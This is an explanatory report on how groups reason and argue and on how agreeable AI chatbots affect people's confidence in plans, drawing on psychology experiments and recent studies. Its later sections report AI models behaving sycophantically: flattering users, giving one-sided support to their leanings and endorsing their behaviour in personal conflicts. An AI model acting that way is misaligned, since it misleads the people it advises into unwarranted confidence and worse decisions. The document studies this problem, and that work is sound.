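Short typed chats between strangers are probably a poor setting for argument. In a pilot with 53 volunteers from a university psychology department, who wrote longer conversations, the share rose from 19 to 57 percent. The study also had no comparison group of people who answered twice without talking, so some of the improvement may come from looking at the cards a second time.

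Copying cannot explain all of it, though. In 44 percent of the groups where somebody ended with the right answer, nobody had started with it. Suppose one member chooses only A, and another chooses A, 4 and 7. Each has made one mistake that the other can correct. The second can explain why 7 matters, and the first can explain why 4 doesn't, which leads them to the right answer, A and 7.

Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) found in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* that groups whose members began with more distinct answers improved more, whether or not one of those answers was right. Once the researchers accounted for this variety, group size did not help predict improvement. However, they did not control who was in which group, and groups that started with unusual wrong answers may have had more room to improve.

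Agreement was a poor sign that a group had found the right answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) rescored 100 of the human groups to compare them with AI agents. Every member ended with the right cards in 11 percent of these groups, and with the same wrong cards in 13 percent. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message.

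### Arguments and confidence

A group could also reach the right answer by following its most confident member, if that person is usually right. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested this by removing the confident person. They gave 42 students in Paris three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

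After each puzzle, the students read an argument from an earlier participant, with no sign of how sure its author had been. Students who had answered wrong and read an argument for the right answer changed their answer in 18 of 40 cases, while those who had answered right and read an argument for the wrong answer changed theirs in none of 35.

The researchers then used a puzzle about three people. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is not, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. In an online experiment, 39 percent of those who gave the usual wrong answer changed their minds after reading one argument.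 The more confident half changed their minds about as often as the less confident half.

Ninety-eight Swiss students tried the same puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22 to 63 percent. In 11 of the 22 groups analyzed, at least one member had started with the right answer, and all 11 groups adopted it, even though the most confident member in four of them had started with a wrong answer. Afterward, 39 percent of the students solved two new puzzles of the same kind alone. Many students had therefore learned the method instead of just accepting another member's answer.

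These results show what arguments can do under good conditions, because Trouche and colleagues chose problems on which arguments were most likely to matter. They also describe studies in which confidence mattered more. In an experiment by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek, pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident person was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Another study found that the only person with the right answer sometimes failed to mention it because they were unsure, and so could not persuade the others.

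### Questions without a demonstrable answer

Psychologists describe the pattern in the Swiss groups as "truth wins", meaning that once one member understands the problem, that person can convince the others. They have found it mainly on intellective tasks, which have an answer that can be proved within logic, mathematics or another system that everybody accepts. At the other extreme are judgmental tasks, such as choosing the more attractive of two designs, which have no provable answer and on which a confident opinion tends to have more influence.

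Most business plans contain both kinds of question. The finance colleague can show that a budget column does not add up, and the head of repairs can show that the warehouse is full. Nobody can prove in a meeting that Polish café owners would rather rent a machine than buy one. If the salesperson is sure they would and the engineer doubts it, the group may well go with whoever sounds more confident. Colleagues can do better by looking for a part of the question they can check, for example by phoning ten cafés.

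Groups do not always reach the correct answer, even when it can be proved. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students, working either alone or in groups of three to five, whether conclusions followed logically from given statements. Groups were more accurate than individuals when the conclusion did follow (81 percent versus 68 percent), but no more accurate when it did not.

Groups did worst when a faulty argument had a believable conclusion. One item stated that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and concluded that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. On items like this, individuals were right 61 percent of the time and groups only 50 percent. When everyone in a group finds a conclusion plausible, nobody has much reason to challenge the argument for it. A plan that sounds sensible to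 everyone in a meeting could go unchallenged in the same way.

### Task conflict and personal conflict

Disagreement at work also causes problems that don't show up in a 15-minute puzzle. Researchers who study teams distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the content of the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction. "This budget leaves out shipping" expresses task conflict, but "You always leave something out" makes it personal, even though the speaker may have the same mistake in mind.

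In the 1990s many researchers came to believe that personal conflict harms teams while task conflict helps them, especially on complex work. Three meta-analyses have since combined studies to estimate the correlation between conflict and performance. A negative correlation means that performance tends to fall as conflict rises.

| Meta-analysis | Samples with task conflict | Task conflict and performance | Personal conflict and performance |
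|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | 25 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| de Wit and colleagues | 95 | −0.01 | Negative |
| Yuan and colleagues | 211 | −0.09 | −0.28 |

De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, found that task conflict and relationship conflict were about equally bad for performance, and advised people to stop assuming that task conflict helps. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The paradox of intragroup conflict*, drew on more than 80 newer studies and no longer found that task conflict did harm. Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, searched for studies up to January 2023, and their estimate for task conflict, given in the *Online Appendix*, falls between the earlier two. Their correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1 percent of the differences in performance between teams,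 while relationship conflict does more damage.

None of the averages supports the claim that more task conflict generally makes a team better, but the effect varies widely between teams. De Dreu and Weingart found that task conflict had a correlation of −0.35 with performance in studies where it tended to occur together with personal conflict, and −0.10 in studies where the two were more separate. De Wit and colleagues found the same pattern, as well as more favorable results for top management teams and for studies that measured decision quality or financial performance. Scrutiny of a plan should affect the quality of decisions, so these results are more relevant to the manager's meeting than the overall average.

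The studies also cannot show what causes what. A team whose product is failing has more to argue about, so poor performance may cause conflict as well as result from it. And the most common questionnaire measures how often people disagree about the work, which is a poor indicator of whether they tested a plan. If the finance colleague finds an error in the budget and the manager corrects it within five minutes, the team has had useful scrutiny with very little conflict. A team that has argued about the same distributor since March would score much higher on conflict. Experiments that vary disagreement directly have produced results more favorable to it, including the one by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in which groups that disagreed beforehand chose the best pilot more often.

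Conflict is productive when people examine the reasons for their disagreement, which is harder when they are hostile. De Dreu and Weingart describe an experiment in which people who expected a cooperative negotiation thought more flexibly and solved problems more creatively than people who expected no conflict, while those who expected a hostile negotiation did much worse. They conclude that task conflict can help only in teams with high levels of trust, openness and psychological safety (members' belief that they can speak up without being punished).

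### Authentic dissent and the devil's advocate

When nobody disagrees with a plan, a manager can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against it, whatever they believe. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared this method with two others in an experiment on business strategy, using groups of business students. In the devil's advocate groups, half the members criticized the other half's recommendations. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the second half developed a rival plan from opposite assumptions. The remaining groups discussed the case until they agreed.

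Both methods with built-in opposition led to better recommendations than discussion aimed at agreement, but the groups that only sought agreement were more satisfied and more willing to work together again. In Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, as summarized by De Dreu and Weingart, people who heard a devil's advocate also made better judgments than people who did not.

In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared an authentic dissenter, who believed the opposing view, with several versions of the devil's advocate, including one who played the role but also held the view. The authentic dissenter led the others to produce more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did.

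Schwenk's results are compatible with those of Nemeth's team, because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no critic, while Nemeth's team compared a devil's advocate with a sincere critic. An appointed critic is probably better than none, but a poor replacement for someone who actually disagrees, such as a finance colleague who thinks the budget is wrong.

One likely reason is that an objection from a sincere colleague is evidence in itself, before anybody has heard the details. Suppose 30 percent of budgets like the manager's have a serious flaw. The finance colleague objects to 80 percent of the flawed budgets and, being cautious, to 20 percent of the sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a budget is flawed once this colleague objects is

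(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 63 percent

A devil's advocate is assigned to object to every budget, flawed or sound, so the objection alone does not change the 30 percent chance that the budget is flawed. The same is true of objections that an AI model produces on request. Listeners can still learn from what the devil's advocate argues, but they have to judge the argument on its merits, and they have an easy excuse for not doing so.

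This suggests that role-play should work best on questions with a demonstrable answer. Trouche and colleagues changed many people's minds with a few printed sentences from a stranger. If someone points out that the budget leaves out shipping, the group can check it, whether or not the speaker is playing a role. Sincerity should matter more when the question is whether cafés want to rent, because a colleague's belief may reflect years of experience that they can't fully put into words.

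The dissenter's persistence probably matters too. Someone who believes the plan will fail can answer follow-up questions, think of further objections overnight and raise the matter again next week, whereas a devil's advocate's job ends when the agenda moves on. Assigning a devil's advocate may even make a group more confident, because members can tell themselves that they have considered the other side. In another experiment from 2001, Nemeth and her colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to prompt thoughts supporting people's original position. These explanations are plausible, but researchers have tested them much less than the basic difference between real and assigned dissent.

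### Groupthink, polarization and deference to rank

Groups can also reason worse than their members, as Moshman acknowledges in a later review of collaborative reasoning. The best-known account of how this happens is groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularized in 1972. Janis argued that in a close-knit group the wish to agree can outweigh the wish to judge the options realistically. Members keep their doubts to themselves, take each other's silence for agreement and pressure anyone who objects. His main examples were disasters in American foreign policy, such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

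Case studies like these are vivid but weak evidence, because Janis already knew which decisions had ended badly. Other close-knit groups may have behaved the same way and been lucky or right. There is better evidence for the individual failures that make up groupthink. Karadzhov and colleagues list several that psychologists have studied, including deferring to other people's preferences and giving too little weight to dissent.

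Polarization occurs when a group that leans one way before a discussion leans further that way afterward. Suppose five colleagues all mildly favor a distributor, and each has thought of two reasons for it and one against. If they share only their reasons in favor, and these are all different, each person hears eight new reasons for the distributor and none against. They all leave more certain, which is a sensible response to the arguments they heard.

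Mercier and Sperber argue that groups polarize in artificial settings, where people have to debate although they already agree. They note that when group members disagree, discussion often brings their views closer together. But people at work often have to discuss things they already agree on. A weekly planning meeting takes place whether or not anybody disagrees, and managers often call meetings to get approval for a plan that colleagues already like.

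Rank can also discourage dissent, a problem these experiments mostly missed because most participants were students or strangers with nothing to lose. In the earlier example, if the finance colleague objects to 80 percent of flawed budgets, hearing no objection lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 30 percent to about 10 percent. But if the manager decides the colleague's bonus and the colleague therefore never objects, the chance stays at 30 percent, and the manager may still take silence for approval. Such a meeting is arguably worse than none, because it makes the manager more confident without providing any evidence about the budget.

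### When a group finds more faults than its best member

For a group to catch a fault in a plan, somebody has to notice it, that person has to mention it, and the others have to act on it. If member *i* notices the fault with probability dᵢ, anyone who notices it speaks up with probability s, and the group acts on a valid objection with probability a, then the chance that the group corrects the fault is

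a × [1 − (1 − s × d₁)(1 − s × d₂) … (1 − s × dₙ)]

Suppose the finance colleague, who is the best at finding faults, would notice a given fault half the time, and each of the other four would notice it a quarter of the time. Working alone, the finance colleague would correct half of such faults. How many the group would correct depends on how its members behave.

| Chance of speaking up (s) | Chance the group acts (a) | Faults the group corrects |
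|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 72% |
| 50% | 67% | 37% |

The group does much better than its best member when discussion is open. It does worse than that member when half of the objections go unspoken and a third of the rest are ignored, and the company would then have been better off handing the plan to the finance colleague.

The calculation also assumes that members notice faults independently. If the other four notice only what the finance colleague notices, they add nothing, however freely they speak. A group therefore needs members who start from different views or know different parts of the business. The results of the card task and the pilot experiment both suggest this.

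Whether people speak up depends largely on what they expect to happen afterward. A manager can encourage them by asking each colleague to write down the plan's weakest point before the meeting, and by giving their own opinion last. People are also more likely to object while the decision is still open, since few will risk annoying the boss over a plan that is already final.

A group can act on an objection most easily when the objector can demonstrate the fault, so it should ask for reasons and not just count votes. In five of the 11 Swiss groups that adopted the right answer, one person had faced colleagues who all agreed on the wrong one, and would have lost a vote held at the start.

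## How an agreeable AI affects confidence in a plan

A manager learns something about a plan from its approval only if a bad plan would have been less likely to be approved than a good one. In the earlier budget example, 30 percent of budgets had a serious flaw, and silence from a candid finance colleague lowered that chance to about 10 percent. Suppose a chatbot approves 95 percent of sound budgets and 85 percent of flawed ones. Its approval lowers the chance of a serious flaw only to 28 percent, so a manager who gives it the same weight as the colleague's silence will be far too confident.

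Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or selectively support its user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for agreement when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. If the manager correctly says that a distributor is the quickest way into Poland, a model that agrees is not being sycophantic.

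Selective support is harder to spot than flattery because everything the model says can be true. A model might give the manager four advantages of a distributor and one drawback, and give an engineer who prefers renting four advantages of renting and one drawback.

In experiments, people who talk to an ordinary chatbot tend to become more confident in their answers. Whether the answers improve depends on the task and on what they would have had instead of the chatbot.

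### How training on human approval favors agreement

Post-training rewards answers people like, so it makes agreement more likely if people prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on April 25, 2025, that made the model too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released the update because the users who tried it liked it. It began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

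Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training of this kind increases agreement. In an idealized version of it, the chance of each answer changes according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how strongly training pushes the model toward high rewards. Suppose a model shown a flawed budget approves it 40 percent of the time and points out the flaw 60 percent of the time. If approval earns a reward of 1, correction earns 0 and β is 1, the new chance of approval is

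(0.4 × 2.72) / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6) = 64 percent

If correction gets a reward of 1 and approval gets 0, the chance of approval falls to 20 percent. The same training can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on which answer gets the higher reward.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models usually favor agreeing with a user or correcting them, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring responses then increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

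Human raters may be less fond of agreement than this account suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable of two responses more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that preference was for agreement with correct claims. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, raters in one collection favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly favored the less agreeable one. How much raters favor agreement seems to depend on who they are and what they are asked to judge.

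Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question also raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A chatbot that remembers the manager's past projects and preferences might therefore be less critical of the next plan than one without that information.

### Why examples that fit a guess add confidence but no knowledge

Selective examples can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence they receive. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model. The modeled person's only mistake is to assume that the AI draws its examples from the world, when it actually chooses them to match what the person has just said.

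The person starts with some evidence, d₀, and several hypotheses that could explain it. Their belief in any hypothesis h is p(h | d₀). The argument then has five steps:

1. The person tells the AI one hypothesis, h*. The chance that they name a given hypothesis equals their belief in it, p(h* | d₀).
2. The AI produces an example, d₁, of the kind one would see if h* were true. The chance of each example is p(d₁ | h*).
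3. The person takes the example as independent evidence and updates each belief by Bayes' rule: p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀). The sum runs over every hypothesis h′.
4. The average belief afterward is each possible updated belief multiplied by the chance of the example that leads to it. Counting every hypothesis the person might have named, that chance is Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀).
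5. This sum is identical to the bottom of the fraction in step 3, so the two cancel. What remains is p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀), added up over all possible examples. The probabilities of all the examples add up to 1, which leaves p(h | d₀), the belief the person started with.

On average, then, the exchange changes nothing, but each person moves toward whichever hypothesis they happened to name. Suppose many managers think there is a 60 percent chance that Polish café owners prefer to buy their machines and a 40 percent chance that they prefer to rent. If owners prefer to buy, 80 percent of examples would show an owner buying, and if they prefer to rent, only 20 percent would. Each manager names one hypothesis to a chatbot, which gives one example that fits it.

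| Hypothesis the manager names | Share of managers | Belief in buying before | Average belief in buying after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners prefer to buy | 60% | 60% | 74% |
| Owners prefer to rent | 40% | 60% | 39% |
| All managers | 100% | 60% | 60% |

If the chatbot keeps giving examples, about eight of every ten will fit what the manager said. After ten such examples, the two groups of managers will each be more than 99.9 percent sure of opposite answers. If the examples had come from real cafés, both groups would have become nearly certain of the same answer, most likely the right one.

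The average stays the same only because some managers in step 1 name the hypothesis they consider less likely. If everyone named their favorite, average belief in buying would rise from 60 to 74 percent regardless of what café owners want. The model also omits any knowledge the AI itself might contribute, which turns out to be important.

### The 2-4-6 task

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using another of Peter Wason's puzzles. Participants learn that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and have to work out the rule. In Wason's original version, people propose further sequences and hear whether they fit. Most propose sequences that match their current guess. Someone who suspects "increasing even numbers" will try 8-10-12, which fits the hidden rule but would also fit many other rules.

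In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers are even, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The researchers randomly varied how the chatbot chose the second and third sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
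|---|---|---|
| From a random list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behavior, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was instructed to be enthusiastic and make them feel intelligent, 11.8 percent found the rule.

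The default chatbot raised confidence by only about 5 points, while random sequences made it fall sharply. That fall was the right reaction, since most people's guesses were wrong and 70 percent of the group that saw random sequences never found the rule. The default chatbot mostly kept people from discovering that they were mistaken. More people dropped out of the random group than the others, but even if all the dropouts had stayed and failed, about a quarter of the group would still have found the rule.

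People whose chatbot gave examples meant to contradict their guess found the rule only half as often as those who saw random sequences. They did better than the group that received confirming examples, but the difference could be due to chance. One possible reason is that contradicting examples are still tailored to the guess. Someone who thinks the numbers go up by 2 and then sees 2-8-14 can switch to "they go up by equal steps". A random sequence such as 40-12-26 rules out guesses about order, spacing and size at once.

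A manager who asks a chatbot to attack the distributor plan may have the same experience. The chatbot objects that the distributor's commission is too high, the manager lowers it on paper, and the result is a slightly different distributor plan. It might be more useful to look at how 20 foreign equipment makers entered Poland and how they fared, choosing the companies without regard to the plan. The analogy is limited because every random sequence in the puzzle obeyed the rule and so was informative, while most randomly chosen facts about Poland would be useless to a company selling coffee machines.

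The experiment also had no group that worked without AI. People on their own tend to test sequences that fit their guess, so such a group might have done no better than the people who used the default chatbot. That habit is also unusually misleading in this puzzle, because the obvious guesses are all narrower than the true rule.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

A larger experiment did include people without AI, and its results look much better for chatbots. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. The set came from earlier research, so the researchers could not pick tasks that suited a particular conclusion. Some decisions had a right answer, such as working out a tax bill or dividing a budget to get the most value. Others depended on what the participant wanted, such as how much of $3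 to send to a stranger.

Participants first said which way they were leaning. They made some final decisions immediately and others after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot either had ordinary instructions or was also instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning. Participants could edit the opening message to the chatbot, which stated their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Sixty-two percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a point if that point was on the participant's side. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, and all of them also gave more support than opposition.

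Even so, the conversations made people less extreme. Without a chatbot, people who had leaned in opposite directions made final choices that were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot lowered the choices of those who leaned toward a higher number by 0.11 standard deviations and raised the choices of those who leaned toward a lower one by 0.10, which narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although in many of them the change was too small to be sure of. On tasks with a right answer, the chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

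Few researchers predicted this result. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82 percent expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart.

The most likely explanation is that lopsided advice can still include arguments the person hadn't considered. Suppose the manager favors a distributor and has thought of four reasons for it and one against. The chatbot lists five reasons for and three against, a ratio close to the one in the experiment. If the lists overlap as much as possible, the manager learns one new reason for the distributor and two against it. People have usually already thought of the arguments on their own side, so an adviser who mostly agrees with them can leave them with more doubts than before.

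The more sycophantic chatbot, however, raised the share of supporting considerations to 77 percent and almost eliminated the narrowing. On tasks with a right answer, it appeared to reduce errors less than the ordinary chatbot, yet it made people more certain. Participants therefore could not have used their confidence to judge which chatbot had helped them more.

### Why the two experiments disagree

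Much of the conflict comes from the studies' different comparison groups. Batista and Griffiths compared a default chatbot to evidence chosen independently of the user's guess, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared one to receiving no advice. A chatbot can be worse than independent evidence but better than no advice.

The tasks differ too. In the number puzzle, the chatbot gave participants only more sequences, and a sequence that fits a wrong guess doesn't reveal that the guess is wrong. In the 30 decisions, the chatbot could explain how tax brackets work or mention a risk the person had overlooked. The mathematical model assumes that the AI adds only examples that match the hypothesis, so it describes the number puzzle well. It fits less well when the AI has relevant knowledge and conveys some of it despite the bias.

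In each experiment, a default chatbot made people more certain. On the 30 decisions, certainty rose by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. People had some reason to be more certain on the decisions with a right answer, since they had also become more accurate, but their added certainty in the number puzzle was unjustified.

Unlike an experiment on executives' forecasts, these two did not include a discussion with peers, so they don't show whether the meeting would have served the coffee-machine manager better than the chatbot.

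### When better answers are also more alike

Making people's choices more alike often helps someone deciding alone, but in a team it can also remove useful differences. Suppose five colleagues each forecast first-year sales in Poland. Working alone, each is typically off by 100 machines, and their errors are independent. If the company averages the five forecasts, the errors partly cancel, and the average is typically off by about 45.

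Now suppose all five consult the same chatbot. Each forecast improves, so that the typical error falls to 88 machines, but the errors now have a correlation of 0.5 because everyone has heard similar advice. The typical error of the average becomes

88 × √((1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5) = 68

The company's forecast is worse even though each colleague's is better. In this example, a correlation of 0.07 between colleagues' errors would cancel the benefit. The actual loss would be smaller, because real colleagues read the same reports and share the same hopes, so their errors are never fully independent.

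A team that argues instead of averaging could also lose some of the prior disagreement that helped groups in the pilot experiment. How much this matters is hard to judge from the 30 decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between people with opposite leanings, not the full spread of choices, and the participants never met for a discussion.

### Quarrels and personal advice

The most worrying results about sycophancy come from conflicts between people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a version instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable and justified, and the other half got one instructed to treat it as unreasonable and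 unjustified.

After eight exchanges, people who used the approving version rated themselves about one point higher on a 7-point scale of how right they were. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They still rated that version's answers higher and were more inclined to use it again. Its answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.

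The comparison exaggerates the effect of approval alone, because the disapproving version pushed people the other way. The later version of the study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), reports having no neutral group because people often took neutral answers as mild approval. It also adds an experiment in which participants who believed the advice came from a person trusted it more than those who believed it came from AI. The advice swayed both groups about equally, so knowing that the adviser is a machine does not seem to protect people much.

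*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, and found smaller effects. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. At the end, those with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than that of people with the neutral version. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with others.

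People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but no more certain than those who used the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than one with a neutral chatbot did. Some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found probably came from disapproval lowering people's confidence.

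In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough than those who talked to a neutral one. The difference was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the same thing happens at work, a manager who talks to an agreeable chatbot could be less likely to show a weak plan to people who would criticize it, even if the manager is no surer that the plan is good.

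### What carries over to a business plan

Chatbots give more support to whichever option the user says they prefer. This finding appeared in nearly all of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks and in every model they tried, and it is the one most likely to hold for business plans. The coffee-machine manager can reasonably assume that a chatbot will offer more reasons for the distributor plan if told the manager prefers it than if told the manager prefers renting. This doesn't necessarily mean the manager will make a worse decision.

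Some of the 30 tasks resemble parts of a plan, including forecasting a company's earnings and deciding how much to produce when demand is uncertain. A manager who would otherwise do these alone would probably do them a little better with a chatbot. But in the experiment, each task's description included the information participants needed, whereas the manager's description leaves out the full warehouse.

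The participants also spent three minutes on a problem someone else had set, while the manager spends an evening on their own plan. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more harm where people's egos or identities are involved. Managers may also have reasons to want a particular answer. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) points out that they often use ambiguity to advance their own department's interests, a practice that a sycophantic model could reinforce.

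The evidence on everyday writing at work is thin but fairly reassuring. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 198 people drafted two emails, one a complaint about the wrong pair of headphones, and revised them after feedback from a chatbot. The final emails were about equally good whether the chatbot was ordinary, sycophantic or told to put accuracy first. However, a short complaint leaves little room for a hidden flaw, and an AI model graded the emails.

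In a second experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day workweek. Their confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the accuracy-first chatbot, compared with 3.6 percent with the ordinary one. They also rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying, so staff whose company gives them a more critical chatbot may prefer another. The preference for less critical chatbots might be weaker for business decisions. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose a chatbot for personal advice, 55 percent picked the sycophantic one, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found extra sycophancy slightly less useful.

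None of these experiments followed a plan until it succeeded or failed, so we don't know how much harm any misplaced confidence would do. The results on personal conflict are relevant to a plan for selling coffee machines because plans cause conflicts too. If the finance colleague objects to the budget and the manager asks a chatbot that evening whether the objection is fair, the manager is in much the same position as the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. The chatbot gets the manager's version of the objection, and the finance colleague is not there to correct it.

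## Experiments that compare AI assistance with human teammates

A few experiments compare people working with an AI model to people working with each other. In the best of these, employees working alone with AI wrote product proposals about as good as those from two-person teams without AI. In another, executives who discussed a share price with peers made better forecasts than executives who asked ChatGPT.

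### Product proposals at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, the field experiment at Procter & Gamble, is the strongest evidence that one person with AI can match a team. Employees worked alone or in pairs, with or without AI, on problems in baby care, feminine care, grooming and oral care. They had good reason to make an effort because the company had promised to show the best proposals to the heads of their business units.

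The experiment ran from May to July 2024. Everyone came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a full solution. The pairs worked by video call. People who used AI had an hour of training in it. Expert judges scored each solution from 1 to 10.

| Arrangement | Solutions | Average quality, in standard deviations above working alone without AI | Share in the top 10% of all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
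| Alone without AI | 154 | 0 | 6% |
| Pair without AI | 115 | 0.24 | 10% |
| Alone with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 8% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15% |

The difference between a person with AI and a pair without it (β₂ − β₁) is 0.37 − 0.24 = 0.13. Based on the published standard errors, the margin of error runs from about 0.09 below the pairs to 0.35 above them. A person with AI may therefore have done anywhere from slightly worse to much better than a pair, with half the labor.

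The difference in average quality between pairs with AI and individuals with AI (β₃ − β₂) is 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so the experiment detected little benefit from adding a second person.

Solutions written with AI were nearly 900 words long, compared with about 380 for those written without it, but length seems unlikely to be the main reason they scored higher. Among people without AI, longer solutions did not score higher, and AI also improved the five short ideas that people started with.

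The case for keeping a human teammate rests on the very best solutions. Pairs with AI were about two and a half times as likely as individuals without AI to produce a solution in the top 10 percent. But the percentages in the table correspond to only 9, 11, 12 and 19 solutions. The gap between pairs with AI and individuals with AI falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the gap between pairs with and without AI falls well short. The result matters to a company that will launch only one product, but the experiment needs to be repeated.

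### How AI changed what specialists proposed

The pairs combined commercial and technical staff because Procter & Gamble expects the two to notice different things. Working alone without AI, commercial staff mostly proposed market-focused ideas, such as a new way to present a product, and technical staff mostly proposed technical ones. With AI, judges rated the two professions' solutions as almost equally technical.

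AI also helped employees who seldom worked on new products. When they worked alone with AI, their solutions scored about 0.32 standard deviations above the baseline, the same as those of pairs without AI that included at least one person who did such work regularly. The chatbot seems to have given these employees much of the guidance an experienced colleague would have given on how to approach the task.

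The pairs without AI may not have combined their expertise very well. Their solutions tended to be either technical or commercial, with fewer in between, and the researchers suspect that the more influential partner's view often won. The evidence for two separate clusters is slight, because their statistic was 0.564 and a flat distribution would score 0.556. Solutions from pairs with AI were more evenly balanced.

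The AI-assisted solutions, although balanced, were more similar to one another in meaning, as measured with embeddings. The researchers report this in an endnote but do not say how large the difference was. The quality of each participant's five ideas varied as widely with AI as without it. The company could therefore have received better proposals but a narrower choice of products.

### How far the Procter & Gamble result extends

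The pairs were mostly strangers who met online for one day. Neither partner had private information, such as knowledge of a warehouse full of spare parts, or a budget that would suffer if the plan went wrong. They mainly offered each other the general outlook of their profession, which a language model can learn from text. The experiment shows that AI can replace that contribution, but it provides much less evidence that AI can replace private facts or criticism from someone who will have to live with the result.

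A team of more than two people would bring more viewpoints, but its members would also spend more time waiting to speak, and one person would have more chances to dominate. It is hard to guess whether a larger team would have done better against the chatbot.

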